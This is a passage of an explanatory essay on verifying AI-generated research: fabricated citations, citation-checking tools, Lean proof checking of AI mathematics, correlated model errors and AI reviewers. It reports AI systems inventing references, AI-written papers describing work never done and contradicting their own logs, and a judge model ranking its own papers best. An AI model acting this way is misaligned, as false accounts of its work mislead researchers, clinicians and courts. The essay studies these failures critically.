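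Such an audit would still miss a claim that accurately reports a refuted study, or an argument that doesn't follow from its properly cited premises. A fabricated reference shows that the authors did not read the source they cited. This is a reason to doubt the rest of the paper, but it doesn't identify what is wrong with it.

### Clinical guidelines and court filings

A fabricated reference could affect patients in several ways. A guideline panel might rely on a review article whose claim has no study behind it, or an author might copy the reference into another paper, making it look better established. Topaz says in the Columbia announcement that other papers already cite some of the fabricated works, and that these works appear in systematic reviews that inform clinical care. Laura-Maria Peltonen, a co-author, warns in the University of Eastern Finland's *International AI-assisted audit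 finds fabricated references in nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical articles* that errors could reach patient care unnoticed.

The reports of the audit don't identify a guideline that recommended the wrong treatment because of a false reference. A properly conducted systematic review needs data from each study it includes, and a paper that doesn't exist has no data to extract. The danger is greater when a review cites a work only as background or relies on another author's summary without checking it.

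Lawyers have continued to submit chatbots' errors to courts since 2023, when American lawyers were fined in *Mata v. Avianca* for citing invented cases. Experience and resources don't prevent these errors. Zhao and colleagues cite a *New York Times* story from April 2026 in which a top law firm blamed AI hallucinations for errors in a court filing.

Zhao and colleagues expect such errors to be more common in legal filings than in science because the law has less infrastructure for checking them. That is doubtful for citations to cases, since legal databases index court decisions thoroughly and opposing lawyers, who have no counterpart in academic publishing, have a strong incentive to look them up. But counting the invented citations that courts have exposed would not give the overall rate, because nobody has checked all the filings.

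### Sanctions and reference checkers

Editors disagree about what to do with a paper that contains fabricated references. Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, both former editors of medical journals, argued in a commentary on the *Lancet* audit that journals should retract it, partly to make other authors more careful. Topaz told Retraction Watch that retraction makes sense when the fabricated references are central to the conclusions, but that a correction may be enough for one or two incidental ones. The publisher PLOS does not automatically treat fabricated references as misconduct, because misconduct requires intent.

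arXiv has taken a harder line. The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn* reports that it threatens a one-year ban for authors who submit unchecked output from language models, including hallucinated references.

Enforcing a ban requires somebody to find the fake references, and the available tools make many mistakes. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, tested five of these tools on 104 references from three documents. They had already checked the references by hand and found 71 sound and 33 fabricated or otherwise faulty.

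| Tool | Faulty references caught (of 33) | Sound references wrongly flagged (of 71) |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

Suppose arXiv ran RefChecker on 10,000 references, of which 39 were fake, as in Zhao and colleagues' estimate. At the rates in the table, it would catch about 38 of the fakes and wrongly flag about 5,050 other references. Those rates come from only three documents, too few to support a forecast, and the software that Sakai and colleagues used flagged only 0.55% of all references. But most of the papers that their software flagged were flagged wrongly, so a moderator who banned authors because of a flag would ban many who had done nothing wrong.

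Errors in publishers' data also cause false alarms. Denny and colleagues often found that a reference was correct in the PDF but damaged in the publisher's database, for example where the software had split the name Chesñevar in two at the ñ.

False alarms matter much less to authors who check their own work. If a tool flagged 20 of 40 references, looking up those 20 might take half an hour, a small part of the time it takes to write a paper. Models can do some of this checking too. Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool that tests links, and the share of dead links in their answers fell below 1%. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, called the tool but kept proposing the same bad addresses.

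## Mathematics, where a machine can check the proof

In mathematics, a program called a proof checker can test whether a paper's argument holds, which a program that looks up references can't do. Proof checkers are almost never wrong, but somebody first has to translate the proof into the checker's language, and a person still has to work out what the translated theorem means.

### How a proof checker works

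Most of the recent machine-checked proofs are in Lean, a language that Microsoft developed in the early 2010s to verify software, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. A Lean file contains a formal statement of exactly what the theorem says and a formal proof that derives it step by step. Both can use definitions and theorems from Mathlib, a shared library that had about 2 million lines in September 2025.

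A small part of Lean, the kernel, checks that every step of the finished proof follows from the axioms or earlier steps by a rule of logic. The rest of Lean can have bugs, and an AI that helped write the proof can make mistakes, but the kernel will still reject a faulty proof. Users therefore have to trust only the kernel. Programmers have written versions of it in several languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to be in the others.

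A formal proof has to spell out much that mathematicians leave unsaid. In *The Shape of Math To Come*, Kontorovich (2025) turned the short textbook proof that the square root of 2 is irrational into about 140 lines of Lean, with help from Claude. For research papers, this work used to be too slow to do routinely. In Spektrum's *Beweisprüfer und KI*, the mathematician Floris van Doorn says that a one-page textbook proof takes days or even weeks to formalise. In *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI*, Klowden and Tao (2026) estimate that formalising a proof takes five to ten times as long as writing it.

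AI has changed this very quickly. In September 2026, OpenAI's models formalised and checked the result of a 166-page paper in 17 hours. In *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, Cook (2026) found it striking that OpenAI posted the formal and ordinary proofs at the same time.

### A correct proof of the wrong statement

Fermat's last theorem says that if n is greater than 2, no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ. Klowden and Tao point out that a careless translation would make the theorem false. In Lean, their example takes two lines:

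```
theorem fermat_fails : ∃ a b c n : Nat, n > 2 ∧ a^n + b^n = c^n :=
  ⟨0, 1, 1, 3, by decide, by decide⟩
```

The first line is the formal statement that there are natural numbers a, b, c and n such that n is greater than 2 and aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ. The second line is the proof, which substitutes 0, 1, 1 and 3 and has Lean check the arithmetic. The proof is correct, since 3 is greater than 2 and 0³ + 1³ = 1³. But natural numbers in Lean start at 0, and Fermat's theorem is about positive numbers, so the file proves something trivial despite its impressive name.

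Anyone can find the problem when there are only two lines to read, but a statement in research mathematics may depend on hundreds of lines of definitions. A person has to inspect three things before relying on it.

How much a reader has to check depends partly on the definitions. If a statement uses Mathlib's definition of a prime number, many people have already read and used that definition. If the file contains its own definition, the reader has to compare it with the standard one. OpenAI's formal statement about the closest vector problem, a question in computational complexity, has 40 definitions of its own, including those of a Turing machine and NP, a standard class of problems.

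The reader also has to look for added assumptions. Lean lets users postpone proving a step by writing "sorry", and lets them add axioms. Software can list both, but assumptions in the theorem itself are less obvious. *The Positive Defect Problem* (2026) sets out conditions under which the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, would break down. Lean has checked every implication in the paper, with no postponed steps and only the standard axioms. But the paper's Lean library doesn't formalize fluids or the Navier-Stokes equations. Its theorems are about sequences and functions of time, and the equations enter only through the theorems' hypotheses. The paper explains this clearly, but a reader who knew only that the theorems had passed Lean could easily think the paper had proved more.

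The last thing to check is statement fidelity, which means that the formal statement means the same as the informal theorem. Changing the order of two phrases can change the meaning. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, give an example from the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack equal balls. The proof bounds the density of a packing inside a ball of radius r by π/√18 + c/r. The intended statement had one constant c for every packing, but the formal proof allowed a different c for each packing. For any single packing, c/r approaches zero as r grows, so the limit of π/√18 holds either way, but a mathematician who needed the same c for every packing could not get it from this proof.

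### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. The average result took as much computing power as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

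About 42% of the main results in OpenAI's repository have Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI described the collection as raw research data and warned that results without a Lean proof might be flawed.

A day later OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated the central argument of one, and that the other two relied on a construction that failed for the same reason. OpenAI also revised 14 others to repair proofs, correct claims or clarify hypotheses. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI found the problems in an internal audit, while Infobae says outside experts found the error behind the withdrawals.

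The 17 manuscripts are 2.4% of the total, which is a minimum because it includes only those that somebody caught within a day. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) reports that an AI reviewer later found mistakes in eleven of OpenAI's preprints. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but some proofs to have errors, possibly serious ones. Sutherland is mainly concerned about the papers that Lean has not checked.

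A kernel catches errors such as a wrong sign, which a tired referee can miss. With a complete Lean proof of the first result, OpenAI would either have found the error before publication or have had a correct proof that avoided it. The table compares what a reader can know about the two kinds of paper.

| Question | Paper with a Lean proof | Paper without one |
|---|---|---|
| Is the main theorem, as formally stated, true? | Yes | There is no formal statement |
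| Does the formal statement match the paper's theorem? | Somebody has to compare them | There is nothing to compare |
| Is the written argument sound? | Somebody has to read it | Somebody has to read it |
| Is the result new and worth knowing? | A specialist has to judge | A specialist has to judge |

With a Lean proof, an algebraist who only wants to use one of the results in number theory can read a page of definitions, perhaps with a colleague's help, and then rely on the result. Otherwise, they have to follow every line of an unfamiliar argument or trust a model that has already made a sign error.

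A formal proof makes almost no difference to somebody deciding which papers to read. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in number theory and thought only seven were relevant. Just one had a Lean proof. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University described some of the texts as AI slop and would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Lean's kernel also doesn't check whether a theorem is already known. Liu mentions a Paul Erdős problem that GPT-5.2 Pro solved in January 2026, with a Lean proof. It turned out to be a question from a 2012 test for China's olympiad team.

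Alex Townsend of Cornell University thinks OpenAI should have announced the verified manuscripts first. This would have taken OpenAI little effort and saved readers from working out which papers they could use.

### A human audit of ten earlier results

On 1 August 2026, OpenAI published ten results with a Lean proof for each. *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) collected 18 assessments, at least one for each of the ten chapters. No confirmed substantive error remains in any main result.

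Since Lean had already checked the proofs, this result is mostly evidence about the written papers and how well they match the formal statements. Three of the ten chapters had only one assessment, and some reviewers accepted long calculations without redoing them. One reviewer of Chapter 8, which proves a bound on the volume of certain convex bodies, asked for a major revision because several passages were too compressed to verify. The other asked only for minor changes, and neither found a mistake.

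The audit in Chapter 6 mistakenly objected that a condition in a proof about quantum games was reversed. In the typeset paper, a bar over a symbol showed that the condition concerned the probability of failure. Software that extracted the text from the PDF had dropped the bar, so the reviewers were reading about the probability of success. Their objection was reasonable for the altered formula, and they withdrew it after looking at the original. A reviewer who finds an apparent error in a theorem that Lean has checked has good reason to suspect a misreading, though the paper could also contain an error that the Lean proof does not.

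Later research independently supports some of the results. Chapter 7 shows that the closest vector problem is hard to approximate within a factor of n^(1/400). Song later improved this to almost n^(1/8), which implies the original result if the two papers use the same definitions. Chapter 4 disproves Connes's rigidity conjecture, which says when an algebra built from a group determines the group. Zhou separately disproved it using one pair of groups, while OpenAI's disproof uses an infinite family.

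Sienicki and Sienicki are not neutral judges of the audit, since they organised it, wrote some of the assessments and used AI to help write the article. They also warn against treating the 18 documents as the work of 18 independent reviewers.

### The Navier-Stokes proof and its Lean version

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that a smooth fluid at rest can develop a singularity in finite time when a smooth force acts on it. At a singularity, some quantity, such as the fluid's speed, becomes infinite. The result establishes statements C and D of the official Millennium Prize problem. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) points out that most people who talk about the Navier-Stokes problem mean the versions without a force. But Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description, told Quanta Magazine he was thrilled that the problem was solved.

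In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared the paper with its Lean version and found that they differ. For example, Lemma 8.6 in the paper bounds the first m derivatives of a solution using m + 4 derivatives of the function it comes from. The closest Lean theorem is weaker because it uses m + 5. The Lean version also has a different bound on the effect of pressure in another step, and a different argument for it.

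The mismatches are in the steps that lead to the theorem, although Liu describes this as a dispute about whether the formal statement captures the informal one. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem. OpenAI replied that its models may have produced two distinct proofs. If so, the Lean proof establishes the theorem, but the 166-page proof that people are trying to learn from still needs a referee. Somebody who wants to use Lemma 8.6 with m + 4 derivatives can't cite the Lean code for it.

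Bastounis and colleagues show how this can happen with a school-level example. They gave GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof that p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and asked for a Lean version. The proof factorised p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which must be wrong because it gives −1 at x = 0, where p(x) is 1. The model used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and produced a correct Lean proof. An AI that keeps revising until Lean accepts its proof will repair errors, and the process gives the reader no sign that the original proof was wrong.

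They also prove that no program can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose, and that the task is harder than any problem in a certain hierarchy of problems that computers are known to be unable to solve. This result covers all possible texts, so it doesn't show how hard it is to match one paper to one Lean file. GPT-6 Astra found the mismatch in Lemma 8.6 in under four minutes when they asked it to look for one.

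### The Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is the claim that certain zeros of a function closely tied to the prime numbers all lie on one line. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved it with Claude. He published a four-page note and a Lean proof of 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files. At one line a second, eight hours a day, a person would need about 600 days to read the Lean proof.

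Checking the proof took much less time. Sutherland ran it through several independent checkers, and Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* reports that one accepted it in 3 minutes 15 seconds and another in 27 minutes 42 seconds. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two of the checkers used have been formally proved unable to accept an incorrect proof. The day after the announcement, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified both the statement and the proof as correct.

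The checks also covered what a kernel does not check. The proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms, so it does not assume the hypothesis under another name. Its statement is identical to Mathlib's existing definition of the Riemann hypothesis, as unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports. Alpöge therefore could not have made the problem easier by wording it differently. Sutherland also used the proof to derive other statements known to be equivalent to the hypothesis, and those derivations would probably have failed if the definition had been wrong.

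The proof extends to the generalised Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, but not for every function that people include under the hypothesis's name. A reader who saw only the headline could misunderstand which functions the proof covers, and would have to check the formal statement.

The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians before it awards the prize, so the listing is no reason to doubt the proof.

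### When checking proofs costs nothing

Kallel and El Louadi argue that if a kernel can check any proof in minutes, people's work moves to deciding what a theorem means and whether it matters. Readers who went through a proof line by line also noticed whether the theorem made sense. Nobody has to read the argument in a Lean proof, so checking the theorem's statement becomes a separate task.

The proofs of OpenAI's ten August results came to 20.6 MB and the statements to 55.6 KB, so a person had to read only the statements, about 0.26% of the material. But the statement files contained 218 custom definitions, and a reader had to compare each with its standard meaning. The statement for the disproof of Connes's conjecture was 223 lines long, and reading it properly took a specialist in the right kind of algebra who also knew Lean and was willing to spend days on another organisation's claim.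 OpenAI's records listed the whole collection as "agent-reviewed", although people may have read some of it without recording this.

Their argument about supply is simple. Suppose the specialists in one subfield can spare 100 hours a month and a statement takes 20 hours to check. They can check five statements a month. OpenAI reported costs of less than $2,000 per problem for the August results, so a budget of $1 million would pay for at least 500 more. Most of those theorems would have a correct proof and no human reader. (The 100 and 20 hours are invented, but the gap would remain large with other plausible numbers.)

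Kallel and El Louadi's main example supports their argument less well than their arithmetic does. Within a day of the August release, a critic said that the groups in the Connes result lacked a property the conjecture requires. Four weeks later people were still arguing about it, and some had asked language models which side was right. An OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Erdős in May without a Lean proof, but a group of mathematicians published a readable version the same day, and the field accepted the result within weeks.

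But Kallel and El Louadi also report that the formal statement includes the disputed property and defines it in the standard way. If so, Lean had already settled the objection, because its kernel would have rejected a proof that the groups had a property they lacked. The critic could still have been right about a different definition, since the statement file contained 22 of its own definitions. The argument continued because few participants could read the file and identify which definition was in dispute.

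They also assume that checking a statement won't become less work. The amount of work depends heavily on how people write the statement. Two of the August results needed only three local definitions each, while another needed 60. For the Riemann hypothesis, reviewers could rely on a definition that mathematicians had put in Mathlib before anyone had a proof. If mathematicians wrote formal versions of other open problems in advance, they could check each statement once, without hurry, and a company that claimed a solution could not choose the wording. This would not help with theorems nobody had thought to ask about, which may be a growing share of what models produce.

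### Is a checked proof enough to build on?

Terence Tao, one of the best-known living mathematicians, thinks mathematicians also need results they can understand and explain. In The Decoder's *Terence Tao says AI drives idea generation cost to near zero*, he compares AI to the car, which was faster than anything before it but clogged streets built for people and horses. Mathematicians who prove something by hand also gain expertise, discover new questions and leave a record of instructive dead ends. These benefits are lost when an AI goes straight from the hypothesis to the result.

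Klowden and Tao write that experienced mathematicians can often "smell" whether an argument is sound before they check it. An argument smells right partly because it explains why the theorem is true and which steps resolve the main difficulties. They worry about "odorless" proofs that pass every formal test but teach readers nothing, and about a flood of papers whose results are correct and new but add little to the subject. Tao accepts this use of AI but wants mathematicians to build separate places for it, such as libraries of rough machine proofs that people can refine.

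The Association for Human Mathematics goes much further in The Indian Express' *‘Mathematicians did not ask for this’*, denying that OpenAI's 722 manuscripts advance mathematics at all and calling for a science centred on human understanding.

Kontorovich is much more willing to use a theorem without understanding its proof. He imagines an AI that writes 100 papers a day, of which 99 are correct. He would not rely on it, because he would have to check all 100 to find the wrong one. He would happily use an AI that wrote only ten papers a year with formal proofs, provided he could read the formal statements, and he would build on its theorems without fear of hidden errors. He has already done this on a small scale, when Google DeepMind's AlphaProof gave him a Lean proof of a minor step. Even an expert could barely follow the proof, but Lean accepted it, so he moved on. Kontorovich advises the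 organisation that develops Lean and so has an interest in its success, but his argument doesn't depend on that interest.

Kontorovich is right about people who only need to rely on a theorem. Many number theory papers prove results assuming the Riemann hypothesis, and mathematicians can now drop that assumption without reading any of the 17 million lines. Tao's concern applies to people who want to do something new with the method. To extend Alpöge's proof to other functions, they would have to know why it works, and Alpöge says he has not mastered much of the mathematics around it. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein has already published a draft explanation. A model may also be able to explain the proof, but readers would have to check the explanation, since Lean has checked only the proof.

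### Why most fields have no proof checker

A proof checker works because mathematicians agree on the axioms and the rules of logic. Klowden and Tao give the example of Edward Nelson, who claimed in 2011 that the basic axioms of arithmetic contradict one another, which would have been a catastrophe for the subject. Other mathematicians found a subtle flaw in his proof, and Nelson accepted this and withdrew the claim. Axioms could not settle the physicists' dispute about copper-based superconductors in this way, because the answer depends on what happens inside the material.

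In medicine and history, a machine can check only part of the work. A program could verify the statistics in a drug trial but not whether the patients took the tablets. It could confirm the sum in an old ledger but not prove who drew up a medieval charter. Scholars in these fields have to judge evidence, and two of them can reason correctly from the same evidence to different conclusions because they started with different views of what was likely.

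Computer science comes closest to mathematics. Its theorems are mathematical, and people used Lean to verify software before they used it for research proofs. A program can prove that software meets its specification, but a person must decide whether the specification describes what the users need. In cryptography, for example, a proof that a system resists one kind of attack does not show that it resists an attack the specification leaves out.

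Theoretical physics and engineering come next, because much of the work is deriving results from equations. Gusev and Bernal Neira set AI agents to work on optimisation and several areas of physical science, and a proof assistant checked some of the results. The agents produced so much in a few weeks that the two researchers expect a full review to take months. They had found no major scientific error in the part they had reviewed. Sienicki and Sienicki, who plan similar audits in physics, chemistry and biology, note that even a perfect derivation can start from an equation that doesn't suit the material or an approximation that fails at high temperature. Most calculations in physics also have no formal version, so physicists usually have to check a model's calculations by other means.

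Tax rules, insurance and financial regulation are partly formal too. A program can check that a calculation follows the rules as a programmer has coded them. But lawyers can still disagree about what the rules mean, and a court's decision can change the answer even when the logic was correct.

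## Tests of AI systems as checkers

Where a proof checker can't help, a reader who can't check an answer could ask another language model to check it. The second model costs almost nothing to use and may draw on more of the field's literature than the reader knows. Some specialists do this too, such as the physicist Matthew Schwartz, who used three models on one project. The value of the second model's approval depends on how often it would have caught an error in the first model's answer.

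### Models that fail on the same questions

Suppose two models each answer 90% of a set of questions correctly, and whether one is wrong doesn't depend on whether the other is. Both are then wrong on 1% of the questions. If they give the same wrong answer in 87% of those cases, they agree on a wrong answer 0.87% of the time and on a right one 81% of the time. An answer they agree on therefore has about a 1.1% chance of being wrong.

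But suppose the second model also fails on half of the questions that the first gets wrong. Both are then wrong on 5% of the questions, and an answer they agree on is wrong about 4.9% of the time. Asking the second model has halved the reader's risk, but independent errors would have cut it to about a tenth.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) gave models a multiple-choice test. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. If 15 models were each right only 75% of the time but erred independently, their majority would be right about 98% of the time. A reader without the answer key wouldn't know which model was best, though, so a vote could still be safer than picking a model at random.

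At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, which the paper takes to mean that the group "knows" the answer. This is weak evidence, because on four-option questions, 15 random guesses would include the right answer 98.7% of the time.

The 87% covers only questions that models got wrong, so it leaves out how often a second model fails when the first does. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) accounts for this by dividing the number of times two models give the same wrong answer by the number of times at least one of them is wrong. On this measure, the two cases in the example score about 0.05 and 0.29.

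Models from different companies can still make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between the two models. More accurate models also tended to share more of their errors. If that continues, better models will make fewer mistakes, but a second model will be less likely to catch the ones that remain.

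*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured the same problem in forecasting. On 568 questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among people. If n forecasters have errors of equal size and every pair has correlation r, averaging their forecasts multiplies the variance of the error by

(1 + (n − 1)r) / n

Averaging three models with r = 0.77 removes only 15% of the variance, while averaging three people with r = 0.2 removes 53%. The comparison is rough because the human figures come from other questions, and because sensible forecasters will all be wrong about a surprising event, however independently they think.

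In all of these tests, the models answered a question separately. Finding mistakes in an existing answer is a different task, and even the model that wrote the answer may be able to do it.

### One component proposes errors and another tests them

Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, describe a program called OSVerify that checks mathematical proofs written in ordinary language. It has no answer key and doesn't use a proof checker. It works in four steps:

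1. An error proposer goes through the whole solution and lists possible errors. It then splits the solution into two parts, splits each of those again, and goes through every part in the same way, with the full solution still available.
2. A validator receives the problem, the solution and one proposed error. It classifies the error as imaginary, minor, or serious enough to invalidate the solution.
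3. The program repeats each classification 16 times and records how often the verdict was "serious".
4. If the share of "serious" verdicts for any one error reaches a threshold, the program rejects the solution.

Nie and colleagues separate finding errors from confirming them because the proposer has to search the whole argument, while the validator only has to examine a single step. The proposer can raise many doubtful objections because the validator should remove the bad ones.

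The study compared OSVerify with simple voting, in which a model judges the whole solution 16 times and the program counts the rejections. More votes didn't help much. On problems from the Putnam, an American university competition, voting rejected 41.4% of invalid solutions with 16 votes and 39.7% with 64. Repeated votes average out a model's random lapses, but they can't reveal an error that the model consistently misses.

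### How much expert time a filter saves

A checker's usefulness depends on its true negative rate (TNR), the share of invalid solutions it rejects, and its false negative rate (FNR), the share of valid solutions it rejects. In one-sided verification, the user sets a limit on the FNR, such as 5%, and then looks for the highest possible TNR. Overall accuracy would be a poor target because when 95% of solutions are invalid, a program that rejects everything is 95% accurate but never accepts a valid solution.

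Let p be the share of candidate solutions that are valid. Out of N candidates, the checker keeps pN(1 − FNR) valid ones and lets through (1 − p)N(1 − TNR) invalid ones. An expert has to review both groups, so the number of reviews for each valid solution kept is

1 + (1 − p)(1 − TNR) / (p(1 − FNR))

The 1 is the review of the valid solution, and the rest is the number of invalid solutions reviewed along with it. If p and FNR are both 5%, the formula simplifies to 1 + 20(1 − TNR). The table applies this formula to the results for gpt-oss-120b, an open model that Nie and colleagues chose because it was too weak to solve the problems reliably.

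| Test set | TNR, voting | TNR, OSVerify | Reviews per valid solution, voting | Reviews, OSVerify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam100 (competition) | 38.4% | 70.4% | 13.3 | 6.9 |
| Hard2Verify (competition) | 69.2% | 84.7% | 7.2 | 4.1 |
| FirstProof-Eval (research) | 35.9% | 58.0% | 13.8 | 9.4 |

Without any filter, an expert would have to review 20 solutions to find a valid one. On the Putnam problems, OSVerify reduces this to about seven, roughly half as many as with voting. This saves an expert a lot of work, but a reader who has no expert to ask gains much less, because only about one in seven of the solutions that pass is valid.

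The same filter helps more when most answers are already right. If 100 of 1,000 answers were wrong, a checker that rejects 70.4% of wrong answers (its TNR) and 5% of right ones (its FNR) would pass about 30 wrong answers and 855 right ones, so 3.3% of the passed answers would be wrong. In the earlier worked example, the lay reader, who also rejected some right answers, reduced this share only to 9.0%, while the specialist reduced it to 1.1%. The checker's rates come from tests on proofs, and nobody has shown that they also hold for questions about drugs or charters.

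The rates in the table are somewhat optimistic because Nie and colleagues picked each threshold using the same solutions they reported results on. In a fairer test, they set the thresholds using 100 other valid Putnam solutions. OSVerify then rejected 45 of 58 invalid solutions and two of 50 valid ones, while voting rejected nothing. Because the test included only 50 valid solutions, OSVerify's true rate of false rejections could still be well above 5%.

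Another weakness of the Putnam set is that its valid solutions are official ones, while language models wrote all the invalid ones, so a checker could do well partly by noticing the difference in style. But OSVerify also beat voting on Hard2Verify, where models wrote both kinds, so style can't explain all of OSVerify's advantage.

Hard2Verify also shows how difficult it is to make an answer key. Experts with PhD-level knowledge of mathematics had marked every step of its solutions, but Nie and colleagues found five invalid solutions among the 42 that counted as valid. One was a proof about a rectangle divided into smaller rectangles, no three of which share a corner. It included the false claim that every cut must run all the way across. A wide rectangle on top of two narrower ones is a counterexample, since the cut between the lower two stops at the wide one.

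### Errors in eleven preprints and a number theory draft

Nie and colleagues also tried OSVerify on research papers, using stronger models. It found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints. Human experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's own models had missed. According to Liu, who worked on OSVerify, the preprints' subjects included distances between points in a plane and the Kakeya problem in four dimensions.

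The main conclusions of all eleven papers survived revision, so a reader who rejected every paper with a confirmed mistake would have discarded eleven good results. The reports were more useful to authors, who could repair the proofs, and to anyone planning to reuse an intermediate step. Nie and colleagues don't say how many false alarms the program raised on these papers, so it is hard to tell how much work the experts needed to confirm the real mistakes.

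Another case involved a draft proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a problem in number theory that had been open for more than 50 years. Twelve rounds of AI checks, with models including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, had found no error in the draft. OSVerify then found one that human readers had also missed. The error affected three places in the draft, and OSVerify suggested how to fix them. It was running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model than GPT-6 Astra, so how it organised the search probably mattered more than the strength of the model.

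If each of the twelve rounds had an independent 50% chance of catching the error, all twelve would miss it about once in 4,000 times. If each had a 10% chance, all twelve would miss it 28% of the time. So either the rounds shared a blind spot or the error was hard for any of them to find. One case isn't enough to tell which, but either way the twelfth clean report adds much less confidence than a reader might expect.

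Something similar happened with an AI-assisted proof of a conjecture about two ways of constructing a basis. Liu writes that GPT-6 Pro drafted the proof, OpenAI's coding agent Codex reviewed it, and OSVerify then found a major error. GPT-6 Pro repaired it, and three more reviews by ChatGPT and Codex found no further errors. OSVerify then found another error, which invalidated the proof.

People who built OSVerify chose these examples, and Liu is also an author of the Manin paper. The examples show that the program can find errors other checks miss, but they don't show how often it misses errors. Liu estimates that checking a paper takes one to five hours and uses less than a tenth of a weekly subscription allowance. The description of a suspected error may be the program's most useful output for a reader outside the field, because a specialist can judge one doubtful step much faster than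 a whole proof.

### Judging research proposals

Mathematicians can usually agree in the end on whether a step is valid, but many scholarly judgements, such as whether a line of research is worth pursuing, have no such answer. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) test models on a question of this kind. They asked experienced AI safety researchers to compare research proposals, all written by Claude Opus 4.6.

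The researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only the 92 comparisons where the researchers were strongly confident and the scores differed by at least two points. The best model, Claude Fable 5, preferred the same proposal as the researchers in 60% of these comparisons, compared with an estimated 77% for people.

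Baig and colleagues calculated the 77% by drawing scores at random from the other researchers who had rated the proposals and counting how often those scores favoured the same proposal. The two scores in a comparison could come from different people, one a stricter marker than the other. Agreement was 83% on the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, so 77% may understate how well one expert can do.

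With 92 pairs, the margin of error for each model is about ten percentage points, and almost every model scored statistically close to chance. Some of Fable's lead may be luck, since the highest of many scores near 50% will usually be above 50%. Fable scored higher, at 69%, on pairs of proposals that answered different research questions. When both proposals answered the same question, models seemed to give too much weight to how directly each one answered it.

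Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although they were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. OSVerify used GPT-5.6 Sol on the Manin draft, so a model that is good at finding errors in proofs may still be poor at this kind of judgement.

The researchers' preferences are an uncertain standard too. One reader of the *TASTE* post on the forum LessWrong thought that neither the researchers nor the models had enough resources to give a considered opinion. Their preferences are opinions about proposals that nobody had carried out. Estimated agreement among the researchers was 53% before the discussions, so a model that disagrees with one expert may well agree with another on an ordinary pair of proposals.

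*SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger set of 1,099 machine-learning proposals, reconstructed from conference submissions and labelled with the reviewers' scores for soundness. The reviewers had seen the finished papers, so their scores are better informed, though reviewers also disagree and miss errors.

Some scientific work falls between these proposals and a proof because it includes both facts that a program can compare and questions of quality. Inc. Russia reports a Carnegie Mellon test in which nine AI systems each wrote papers on 15 open problems in fields such as plasma physics and materials science. GPT-6 Astra judged all 135 papers, and 114 failed on scientific integrity. The most common failure was describing work that the systems had not done. Some papers gave figures that contradicted the systems' logs.

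Scientists agreed with the judge about the direction of the research in every case, but about scientific quality in only around two thirds of cases. The judge, GPT-6 Astra, was also one of the nine systems, and it rated its own papers the best. They made up 11 of the 21 papers with no violations. They may have been the best, but a model's ranking of its own work is weak evidence of that. A reader could put more weight on a specific finding, such as a number that doesn't match the log, because another person can check it.

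### People judging with critiques and debates

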